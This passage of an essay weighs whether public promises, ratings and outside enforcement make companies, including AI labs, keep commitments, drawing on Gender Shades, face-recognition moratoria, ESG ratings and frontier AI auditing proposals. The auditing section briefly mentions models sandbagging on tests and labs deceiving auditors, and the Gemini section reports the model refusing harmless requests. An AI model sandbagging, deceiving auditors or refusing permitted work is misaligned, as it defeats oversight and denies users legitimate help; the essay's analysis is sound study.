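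From the year before adoption to the year after, the adopters' scores rose by 0.23 relative to their matches' scores. The difference was still about 0.21 four years after adoption. Much of the relative gain arose because the matched companies' scores fell by about 0.15, so by these estimates the adopters' own scores rose by less than 0.1. The devices may have done more to keep companies from becoming less receptive to activists than to make them more receptive.

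Companies that adopted a report or committee may also have differed in ways the matching missed, such as having a new chief executive who wanted both the committee and better relations with activists. To test one version of this worry, the study ran the same comparison on ratings of the companies' social responsibility and found no significant difference between adopters and their matches. A general rise in responsibility therefore did not explain the result. But this is discouraging for anyone who hopes that promises lead to better conduct, because the companies became readier to agree with activists without becoming measurably more responsible. The score for that readiness also counts agreeing to write another report as much as agreeing to clean up a factory.

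The ratings are a rough guide. They came from KLD, an agency that assessed companies for socially minded investors, and the study uses estimates for many missing values. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel) found that the environmental "concerns" KLD listed summarized a company's past pollution fairly well, but its "strengths" did not accurately predict later pollution. So the study shows a lasting change in procedure but doesn't settle whether the companies' conduct improved, since KLD may have missed improvements.

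McDonnell and her co-authors compare the process to a slower version of the one Selznick saw in the Tennessee Valley. In their account, activists gradually co-opt the company, which had adopted the devices to protect itself from them. The researchers also say that activists may grow milder as they get closer to the company, but they did not test this.

### Poor ratings and rated rivals

Pollution is easier to measure than responsiveness to criticism. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines how several hundred companies reacted to environmental ratings from a prominent independent agency. An agency may choose to rate companies that differ from the rest, so simply comparing rated and unrated companies would mislead. The study therefore used a period when the agency widened its coverage and companies received ratings for reasons that had little to do with their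 own behaviour. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from companies with poor ratings, especially those that could improve at low cost or had most to gain from improving. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* reports that companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none.

This supports only part of the argument, because the companies had not promised anyone a good rating. It does show that outcomes can change after an outsider sets a standard with no legal force. Responsible Care, despite its codes, did not achieve such a change in emissions. The difference may be that an outsider graded the companies. An annual index that scores AI labs on how much they disclose relies on the same mechanism.

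Newer evidence is less encouraging. *The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) examined what happens when an agency changes a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating. Investors noticed, and shares in downgraded companies returned 2.37% less than expected over the next year. But the paper found no significant effect on the companies' later capital spending, and the companies adjusted their practices only in governance, which a company can usually change without changing what it makes.

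Competitors may add to the pressure. Chicago Booth also describes research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, who also worked on means–ends decoupling. They combined KLD's ratings of manufacturers with the pollution figures companies must report to the US government. Rated companies cut their emissions more when KLD also rated their peers, and having rated peers could influence even unrated companies.

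### How the labs put it

People inside AI companies make the same argument. Anthropic, which revised its safety framework in 2026, has described the policy as an internal "forcing function". Like Koep's executive, the company was using a commitment device, but for a much larger decision. It published the safeguards that a more dangerous model would require, hoping its own staff would treat them as conditions for a launch. An employee who thinks a safeguard isn't ready can then point to a published rule instead of relying on the goodwill of whoever runs the product.

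Anthropic's leaders also speak of a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a better practice and its competitors copy it because they don't want to look worse to customers, recruits or governments. Sharkey and Bromley's result is about the closest thing to a measured example. But the manufacturers they studied were competing over a quantity that the government made them all report in the same units, whereas each AI lab writes its own safety framework and defines its own thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first one in 2023, when governments were also asking for them. This shows labs competing over documents, and the lab with the best framework does not necessarily have the safest models.

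### When the critics, the staff or the penalty are missing

All of these mechanisms need somebody to notice the gap between what a company says and what it does, and that person needs evidence to check. Years of complaints from BankTrack, a network that existed to make them, undermined the banks' success story. If BankTrack had closed in 2005, the banks could have kept counting signatures as success. Critics of AI labs also have to rely on a record that the lab mostly produces itself. A campaigner can visit a dam, and a chemical company has to file its emissions with the government, but an outsider who reads that a lab "tested extensively" may have no way of finding out what the test was.

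Companies that listen to critics may also get more criticism for it. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists are most likely to target the most receptive and the most resistant companies, and leave the neutral ones alone. This keeps up the pressure on a company that has started listening, but it also gives the company a reason to stop.

Staff matter most when outside critics lose interest. If the people hired to keep a promise leave, or the lab disbands their team, the lab still has the policy but nobody whose work depends on it, and any replacements may not know it was meant to be more than a formality. The employees who took the promise most seriously are also the most likely to resign when the lab breaks it. Tilcsik's mechanism then works in reverse, and each broken promise leaves a staff less inclined to object to the next. Promises also take time to bind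 a company. McDonnell and her co-authors followed companies for up to four years after adoption, and in that time a lab may release a dozen models and reorganise its safety team more than once.

For a promise to bind a company, the company also has to lose something by retreating from it. None of the 300 companies in McDonnell's sample that adopted a report or a committee ever gave it up, but a large company spends very little to keep either one. A lab that kept a promise to halt training or release could lose its lead over its competitors, so McDonnell's finding is poor evidence that a lab would keep such a promise.

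Publicity can even make retreat more attractive. In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), an article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos describe how KLD began in the early 1990s to label companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. KLD hoped that the other companies would give more. They did not, and the companies that had earned the label cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits on average to about 1.5%. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money and did not want the extra scrutiny. Analysts and institutional investors did later penalise companies with favourable ratings.

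A public promise therefore binds a company only if the people watching want it kept and can punish the company for breaking it. A lab's investors, for example, may read the same safety framework as its critics and think it is too strict.

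## The case that outside enforcement decides what survives

Companies may keep their promises mainly because somebody can punish them for breaking them. People who take this view care little whether the lab with the hiring assistant was sincere about its bias test. They ask whether anyone outside the lab can rerun the test, what the lab would lose from a bad result, and which employee would have to explain it. If a large customer's lawyers want the score before they renew the contract, and a named manager loses a bonus when it worsens, the test should outlast a change of chief executive. With no outside check and nobody inside responsible for the score, the test will probably disappear in the first busy quarter.

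The argument covers both outside pressure and internal responsibility. A company can have either without the other, and the evidence for each is different.

### Factories that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had formally committed to regulate themselves. These facilities were more likely to follow through and improve their compliance when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors.

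They were also more likely to follow through when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, which counts against the view that only fear works. Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply, depending on the tools regulators use. A manager who signs a commitment to placate an angry regulator achieves that aim by signing, and may then have little reason to follow through. Sincerity seems to matter somewhat, though Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters.

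Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Self-regulation worked worst where the public needed it most, a pattern similar to that of the chemical companies in Responsible Care. Regulators don't choose at random whom to watch, so closely watched facilities may have differed from the rest in ways the data didn't capture.

Several AI labs published their first safety frameworks before any law required one, which is a favourable sign on this evidence. But no regulator was watching them or their competitors closely at the time, which is less encouraging.

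### Which diversity measures changed management

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tested whether anti-discrimination procedures helped anyone at work, which the court rulings that Edelman studied could not show. Larger private employers in the United States must report the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff to the federal government every year. The researchers matched these reports for 708 workplaces, from 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven diversity measures. They then compared each workplace before and after adoption, adjusting for national trends and for changes in its size, workforce and legal troubles.

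They reported results as changes in odds, meaning the share of managers who belong to a group divided by the share who do not.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
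| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Plans, committees and full-time staff all make somebody responsible for the figures. A federal contractor's affirmative action plan, for example, had to set goals and a timetable, and the contractor was supposed to put an official with access to top management in charge of it. Earlier research that Kalev and colleagues cite found that almost no employer reached its written goals, but the goals still had positive effects. Training and ratings, by contrast, tried to change how individual managers thought and made nobody responsible for the result. They worked somewhat better at workplaces where somebody was responsible.

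Kalev and colleagues also found that the first employers to adopt a measure, supposedly the most committed to it, got no more out of it than employers who adopted it later because it was fashionable.

Outside pressure had effects of its own. A federal compliance review of a contractor's employment practices raised the odds for white women and Black men by about 8%. A discrimination lawsuit raised them by about 15% for white women and by less than 5% for Black women and Black men. Holding a federal contract, and so being subject to the rules, brought no direct gain by itself, and only about a third of contractors ever faced a review. Kalev and Dobbin (2006) note in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* that earlier studies had also found that reviews helped Black employees, but that evidence for the years after 1980 was sparse.

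Federal oversight also changed the effects of the weaker measures. Training was followed by lower odds for white and Black women at workplaces without federal contracts, but by higher odds for white women and Black men at contractors. Kalev and colleagues think this is because contractors typically put someone in charge of compliance. But they found no sign that the measures worked better in the 1970s, when administrations actively enforced the rules, than under Reagan. That suggests someone in charge of compliance inside a company can keep a measure working after the government stops actively enforcing the rules.

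Even the best measures changed little in absolute terms. Setting up a committee raised Black women's share of managers from 1.4% to 1.8%. "Management" in the federal reports covers everyone above a first-line supervisor, so the study cannot show who became an executive. As the pessimists would have predicted, employers did not especially favor the measures that worked. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had diversity training, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

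### Nike's inspectors

In the 1990s, labour campaigners targeted Nike over conditions in the factories that made its shoes and clothes. Nike responded with a code of conduct for its suppliers and factory audits. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) uses data from those audits, covering more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005.

Nike's suppliers faced inspections and could lose a powerful customer, but checking and the possibility of punishment weren't enough. Locke and colleagues found that monitoring alone had produced only limited results, despite Nike's considerable effort and spending. Conditions improved much more where Nike combined monitoring with help on the causes of the problem, such as helping suppliers schedule their work better. A factory that can't plan its production will keep its workers late to meet an order, even if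 the code of conduct forbids it.

*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) gives a cleaner test of that idea. Nike had encouraged suppliers in 11 developing countries to adopt lean manufacturing, which organises production to cut waste and catch faults early. Across a panel of more than 300 factories, the researchers compared changes at those that adopted it with changes at those that had not. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in breaches of labour standards, mostly on wages and hours, but had no detectable effect on health and safety.

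Nike's suppliers were not unusual. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay* summarises studies in which major labour and environmental violations persisted at exporters under private monitoring. A defender of enforcement can reply that private customers rarely impose serious penalties, partly because the customers inspecting a factory also want its goods cheaply and on time. Christmann and Taylor (2005) offer some support in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, where they found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply with a standard based on their customers' preferences and monitoring, the sanctions they expected, and their own capabilities.

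The reply is reasonable, but it can be used to excuse any failure, since somebody can always say the penalty should have been larger. It also neglects capability, which is on Christmann and Taylor's list and was a factor in Nike's factories. If a lab doesn't know how to remove a bias from its hiring assistant without making the product useless, a fine may lead it to withdraw the product, but it still won't know how to fix the model.

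### What an AI auditor could check

Governments rarely inspect AI labs the way they inspect factories, so most proposals for enforcement start with independent auditors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) drew lessons from audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable, and that much depends on how the institutions around them are designed. Auditors put little pressure on a company if they need its permission to investigate and nobody has to act on their reports.

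*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI labs. Some of its more than forty authors are from METR and Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates to do the audits. They want auditors to use confidential information to verify labs' safety and security claims and to judge labs' practices against outside standards. Because an audit can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of close supervision, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a finding deserves.

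At AAL-1, or limited assurance, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system. The auditor can send queries to several versions of the model, switch some safety filters on and off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. In the hiring assistant example, the auditor could submit matched CVs and discover that the model marks down Black applicants, but would largely have to trust the lab's claim that employers get the same model.

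An AAL-2 audit, which offers moderate assurance, takes months at least and covers how the company makes decisions. Auditors repeat a sample of the lab's own tests to confirm that it ran them as described, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one on sale. They also look for sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. They read release checklists and records of concerns that staff escalated, and they ask employees how decisions are made in practice. The auditor could therefore learn whether a manager had overruled the team that ran the bias test.

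AAL-3, or high assurance, requires several years of oversight, with access to every model's internal workings and the authority to examine anything that looks worrying. An auditor could then find a version of the hiring assistant that the lab had built for one large customer and never mentioned in its system card. At AAL-4, auditors verify continuously and know the company's models, computing hardware and management well enough to detect active attempts to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade", meaning rival states could rely on it.

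In January 2026 they rated the best existing practice at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year if labs and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets, and said that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally possible. This matters for the argument about enforcement because audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

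Auditors can also be wrong about a company even when they are right about what they examined. A lab may offer its safest model for inspection while its staff use a riskier one internally, or it may loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover whole companies and findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

None of this makes a bad result expensive for a lab. Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on buyers, insurers and governments to do that. A government could refuse to buy unaudited models for its hospitals or armed forces, and an insurer could charge more to cover them. The plan depends heavily on these outsiders caring about the audit's content, not only about whether the lab has a certificate.

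### Paid auditors, paperwork and weak governments

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want to require auditors to disclose their financial ties, ban companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between labs and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They would have a body oversee the auditors with the power to revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one Congress created for US accounting in 2002 after Enron collapsed. These precautions are sensible, but the chemical industry's experience should lower expectations, since outside certification of Responsible Care members had no discernible effect on their emissions.

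An AI auditor funded by a charitable grant instead of the lab still needs the lab's permission to do its work. Labs that grant access to confidential information can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public gets to read. An auditor is also not very independent if the lab can deny it access the next year.

Enforcement can also reward paperwork. If a regulator checks for a document, companies will produce it, as the employers Edelman studied did. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to read about a company instead of what is most dangerous. The diversity research is somewhat reassuring, because federal reviews changed who became a manager, not just what was in the personnel manual. But those reviewers could count managers, and nobody has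 an equally simple way to measure how close a model came to helping someone make a weapon.

Another worry is that rules will force labs to keep using immature methods. Researchers constantly replace their tests as AI models outgrow them, and a law that named a particular test might oblige labs to run it for years after it had stopped distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones. The American employment reports suggest a partial solution. Congress and the agencies told employers what to count every year but let most of them choose their own diversity programmes. Kalev and colleagues later used three decades of comparable figures to show that some of the most popular programmes did little. A law requiring all employers to provide diversity training would have mandated one of the weakest. Legislators could similarly require labs to report incidents and open their records without prescribing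 the test, although they would still have to decide what counts as an incident.

The hardest objection for enforcement's defenders to answer is political. Somebody has to want the rules and be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed needed. But private auditors need standards to audit against, and labs need strong reasons to meet them, so enforcement still depends on governments and large customers. In many other industries, strict oversight began only after a major disaster. Even if only enforcement works, knowing that is of very little use to a critic who faces a lab this year in a country that does not intend to enforce anything.

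An outside critic might do better to get a promise from the lab. Brundage and colleagues argue that early, informal norms about access and disclosure can shape what later laws can require. If so, promises matter even if they never bind anyone directly, because they give legislators something to enforce. Pessimists would answer that this lets the lab write part of the law, since the lab wrote the promise.

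### Where the three views part

All three views predict that a lab will fix a fault if the fix takes an engineer an afternoon and pleases customers. They differ over changes that are burdensome for the lab. If a lab keeps a burdensome promise for years, although nobody could have punished it for retreating, that is evidence that promises gradually constrain labs. If labs keep such promises only where a customer, court or regulator can check and penalise them, enforcement is the better explanation. If they satisfy the inspectors while the original harm continues and the campaign against it fades, the pessimists are right, and enforcement has helped to quiet the critics.

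| Question | Absorption disarms criticism | Promises slowly bind | Outside enforcement decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do measured results improve?** | Only where the fix is cheap or helps sales | Gradually, even without a regulator | Where outsiders can repeat the measurement and someone must answer for it |
| **Does disclosure last?** | The document survives but loses its awkward contents | Yes, because people would notice its withdrawal | Only while a law or an important customer requires it |
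| **Do promises bind?** | Labs keep the easy ones and rewrite those that would delay a release | Increasingly, as staff and critics hold labs to them | Only if an outsider can detect a breach and make it costly |
| **Are outside findings acted on?** | Labs fix small faults, advertise the testing and release on schedule | More often over time, as evaluators and safety staff gain influence | When the evaluator can publish freely or somebody with power is waiting for the result |
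| **Can critics keep speaking?** | Those who join or depend on labs grow quieter | Yes, and labs become more willing to listen | Only with legal protection or an income the lab does not control |

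## Whether fairness audits changed the products

In one case, researchers tested AI products both before and after the companies responded to criticism. In May 2017, *Gender Shades* tested three products that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Joy Buolamwini of MIT ran the audit with Timnit Gebru, who worked at Microsoft by the time the results came out. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products in August 2018, along with two that the first audit had left out.

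### Faces from six parliaments

The photographs that researchers normally used for testing made this kind of software look more accurate than it was. Some well-known collections were more than three-quarters male, and in some almost 95% of the faces were lighter-skinned, so a product could fail on most darker-skinned women and still get an excellent score. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. About 45% of the people in it were women and 46% had darker skin, as classified by a dermatologist on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types.

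The audits reported errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Averages for all women and for all darker-skinned people would have hidden much of the problem, because the software did worst on darker-skinned women.

The auditors notified the vendors much as security researchers report a software vulnerability. In December 2017 they sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii the paper with the company names removed, which gave them time to respond before the named results reached *The New York Times* in February 2018. All three vendors then released new versions. IBM's came 66 days after the December message, Microsoft's after 189 days and Megvii's after 190.

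Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three audited vendors. The rate was 31.37% at Amazon and 22.50% at Kairos, the two companies that were not in the original audit. The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Vendor | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
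|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| **Megvii (Face++)** | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| **IBM** | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| **Kairos** | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| **Amazon** | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, and the auditors' retest found 16.97%. Without the retest, the public would have had only IBM's figure. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with very high confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

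### How much credit the audit deserves

The main weakness of the comparison is that it has no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have been improving, from a worse start. The vendors were not a random sample either. The auditors had picked the first three partly for their market share, and added Amazon after news that police were using its software. With five companies, one unusual engineering team could change the result.

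The evidence suggests that the *Gender Shades* audit influenced the vendors' new versions. These improved most for darker-skinned women and hardly at all for lighter-skinned men, for whom there was little room for improvement. A general upgrade might have produced some of that pattern, but IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. IBM's arrived so soon after the audit that some of the work may already have been under way. Most likely, the vendors could have fixed the problem earlier and the audit made it urgent, especially since each could see its rivals' results in the same table.

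The vendors could also have tuned their products to this one test. The auditors had not given anyone the photographs before the retest, but the paper described how to assemble a similar set. A bigger problem is that the audit tested how well the products guessed someone's sex, while most people worry more about other uses of face recognition, such as police matching a suspect's photograph to a name. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, and in checks of whether two photographs showed the same person, it found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The vendors had fixed the fault the auditors measured, but that fix may not have reduced errors in identifying suspects, which could get someone arrested.

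One attempted fix also caused a new problem, because IBM assembled a large collection of varied faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to help train face-recognition software.

Even with those reservations, this was a change in outcome, which is more than Responsible Care achieved on emissions. The vendors also had good commercial reasons to make it, since cutting their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points gave every customer a better product. Like the poorly rated polluters that Chatterji and Toffel studied, the vendors responded to a poor assessment from an outsider when they could readily fix the problem.

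### The demand that accuracy could not meet

Many critics did not want police to have better face recognition. A system that recognises everyone equally well can also track everyone equally well, and accuracy does little for a person the police should not have been tracking. Engineers could deliver equal accuracy, but ending sales to police meant giving up customers.

Meeting the demand for more accurate facial recognition seems to have strengthened the demand to restrict it, contrary to the pessimistic view. Campaigners who wanted a ban found that error rates were effective in getting legislators' attention. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville restricted or banned city use of the technology. In a 2018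 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's Rekognition software matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots (Fortune, 2020). Amazon disputed the test.

The companies agreed to limit sales only in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive wrote to Congress that the company would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, which it hoped "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Microsoft then said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law regulated it. The timing, two years after the audit, suggests that the protests mattered more than any new measurement, although the audit had given the companies a reason they could cite.

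### Where the three moratoria stand

IBM made the broadest promise, and its later contracts are the hardest to reconcile with what it promised. It withdrew the product that the auditors had tested, but two months after the letter to Congress it had a £7 million contract with Britain's interior ministry for a platform that police could use to search for biometric matches, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. In 2023 IBM won a larger contract, which Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* described as a return to the market IBM had abandoned. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* valued the contract at £54.7 million and listed its uses as immigration control, passports, visas and police investigations. It runs until June 2028, according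 to the Home Office's *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023).

IBM told TechSpot that the British system was consistent with its promise because the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition, and the system could not take in video, so nobody could use it to scan a crowd. The video restriction is a real limit, but IBM's letter to Congress had condemned racial profiling and mass surveillance in terms that led many readers to think it was leaving the business. The promise covered only "general purpose" systems, which excludes a system built to order for one government, however many people's faces are in it.

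Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 without giving an end date or, as the Associated Press noted, a reason. It is still in force. The terms of service for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, updated in May 2026, suspend the use of Rekognition's face comparison "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", with an exception for missing persons. Amazon's original announcement did not mention criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that wording in archived copies of the terms only from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement.

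It is also unclear which agencies the moratorium on police use covers. In January 2024 journalists noticed that the FBI had listed Rekognition among its AI tools, for finding things like weapons and nudity in images. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces and that nothing in the listing showed a breach of the moratorium, which may well be right. But Computer Weekly also asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as the FBI, and Amazon did not answer that in its statement. AWS also sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person has to make any decision that affects someone's liberties, and the agency has to tell the public how it uses the system. Those conditions would be pointless if no such agency could use it. Perhaps AWS wrote them for investigators other than police departments,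 or for use after the moratorium ends.

A former employee has accused Amazon in a British lawsuit of breaking its promise by supplying face recognition to UK police, which Amazon denies. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* says that some of the claims treat any purchase from AWS as a purchase of Rekognition, and nobody had verified the documents when it reported on them.

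Microsoft has done the most to turn its promise into rules. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply before using its face-recognition services, and withdrew its classifiers of gender and other sensitive attributes. *Gender Shades* had tested the gender classifier, and Microsoft had since repaired it. In 2024 the company extended the police ban to the language models it sells through its Azure OpenAI service, as Quartz reported. A code of conduct from April 2025, which covers Microsoft's AI services generally, forbids face recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". It also forbids police anywhere in the world from using face recognition in real time on body or dashboard cameras. The first rule does not mention federal agencies, though other parts of the code would restrict them.

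The promises have survived for six years without a law to enforce them, which is better than many critics expected and supports the view that promises bind. The companies have probably given up little revenue by keeping them, because police departments were never a large part of their business. Each promise, as currently worded, also leaves the company some room to sell to a national government.

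Police could still get facial recognition because specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI never joined the moratoria. A company's refusal to sell does little for the person being scanned if another supplier will sell it. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security plan to give local officers the software that federal immigration agents use. All three companies had invited Congress to act, but it has still not passed a general law. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that legislators reintroduced a bill in September 2026 under which federal agencies would need explicit permission from Congress for such systems.

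### What companies report about language models

Language models are harder to audit. For each portrait in the parliamentary collection, the auditors counted one answer as correct. A chatbot can write about anything and word its reply slightly differently every time, and people disagree about which replies are biased. Outsiders can still test a chatbot, but a single error rate can't summarize its behavior.

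*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of who does this testing. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scores each on seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance between groups, privacy and environmental impact. A subject got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

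The gap is real, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on these subjects, and a paper on bias in language models will naturally describe a bias test in detail. They included developers' reports because a model had come out, and scored them 0 on everything they left out. The comparison therefore shows where to look for detailed evidence about bias, but not that a typical outsider is three times as careful as a typical lab.

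The trend within companies is more worrying, since it does not depend on that comparison. Meta described its bias tests in some detail for its early language models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Reporting on environmental impact fell even further. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on that subject, so developers evidently knew how to report it, but those released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The bias scores fluctuated more, and they rose from 0.32 in the second-to-last quarter of the study to 1.09 in the last. The last quarter covers only 11 models, so the rise could be a recovery or just a different mix of companies.

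The researchers also interviewed ten people from model developers. One, from a for-profit company, said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said toxic output gets more attention because companies already treat it as a danger to their reputation. The first interviewee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews cannot establish how the industry works, but that last remark fits what both the pessimists and the defenders of enforcement expect.

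None of this shows whether the models became more biased. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully developers reported a test, not how good the test was, and a lab may run tests that it never publishes. An outsider cannot distinguish a lab that tests without publishing from one that has stopped testing. After *Gender Shades*, the vendors' customers could compare five products on the same photographs. Someone choosing a language model today usually has only a paragraph about testing from one company and nothing from another.

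Some bias tests survive in system cards. The most common is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, which academics published in 2021. Each item is a very short story with a multiple-choice question. For example, an old man and a young man are trying to book a taxi, and the model has to answer which of them was having trouble with the phone. If the story doesn't make this clear, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. OpenAI reported BBQ results for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic reported them for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

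Recent models answer nearly all of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly, which is some progress. But BBQ has the same weakness as the quiz in the hiring-assistant example, because people who ask a model to rate a CV don't give it "cannot be determined" as an option.

### Gemini's images

Google's Gemini shows how a company can take fairness criticism seriously but apply it in the wrong place. Image generators were known for drawing chief executives as white men and cleaners as women, so Google tuned Gemini's image feature to show a range of people. In February 2024, users discovered that it did this even when they asked for German soldiers of 1943 or the American founding fathers, and that it sometimes refused to draw white people at all. Within days, Google stopped the feature from generating images of people.

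Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior executive responsible, published an explanation the next day and gave two causes. The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, so it sometimes overcompensated. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and sometimes refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Google brought back images of people that August, with a newer image model.

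The vendors of 2018 had mostly changed their training data to improve the software's performance on faces it had handled badly. Google added a correction to an image generator whose underlying biases remained. The correction worked for requests like "a doctor", where variety is reasonable, but failed for a particular army in a particular year, because it could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of request. Google had presumably checked that the pictures were diverse, but testing a handful of historical requests would have exposed the fault before users found it.

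Google had changed what the product did, so this was an embarrassing mistake rather than ethics washing. But it gave an argument to people who thought fairness work was itself a form of bias, and some of them were soon in government.

### From social bias to political even-handedness

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that criticized an AI model for changing the race or sex of historical figures and required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The labs were already moving in this direction. When Meta released Llama 4 that April, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it had worked to reduce that lean in its own models.

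In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others with a liberal or conservative slant. OpenAI checked whether the model voiced its own political opinions, covered only one side or inflamed the user's views. Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same help from a left-leaning and a right-leaning perspective, and a grader judges whether the model put equal effort into both replies. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%.

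Anthropic's test is similar in design to *Gender Shades*. Both compare treatment between groups and put named rivals in one table. But Anthropic ran this test on its own product, chose the topics and used Claude as the main grader. It did check the grading with an OpenAI model and release the test for others to use, so its rivals can at least dispute the result. Political even-handedness is also reasonable to test, because a chatbot that writes a better essay for one party than for the other is treating people unequally, and hundreds of millions of people use these systems.

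Anthropic has so far added the political test without dropping the older one, since its card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported both the political results and BBQ, a test of social bias. Meta seems closer to replacing one with the other, at least in what it publishes, because it emphasised political lean while reporting less on social bias. But the decline that Reuel and colleagues measured began well before the order, so the new tests cannot have caused all of it. A busy team may also drop the older test without anyone deciding to, if the political results go to a government buyer and the social bias results go into an appendix.

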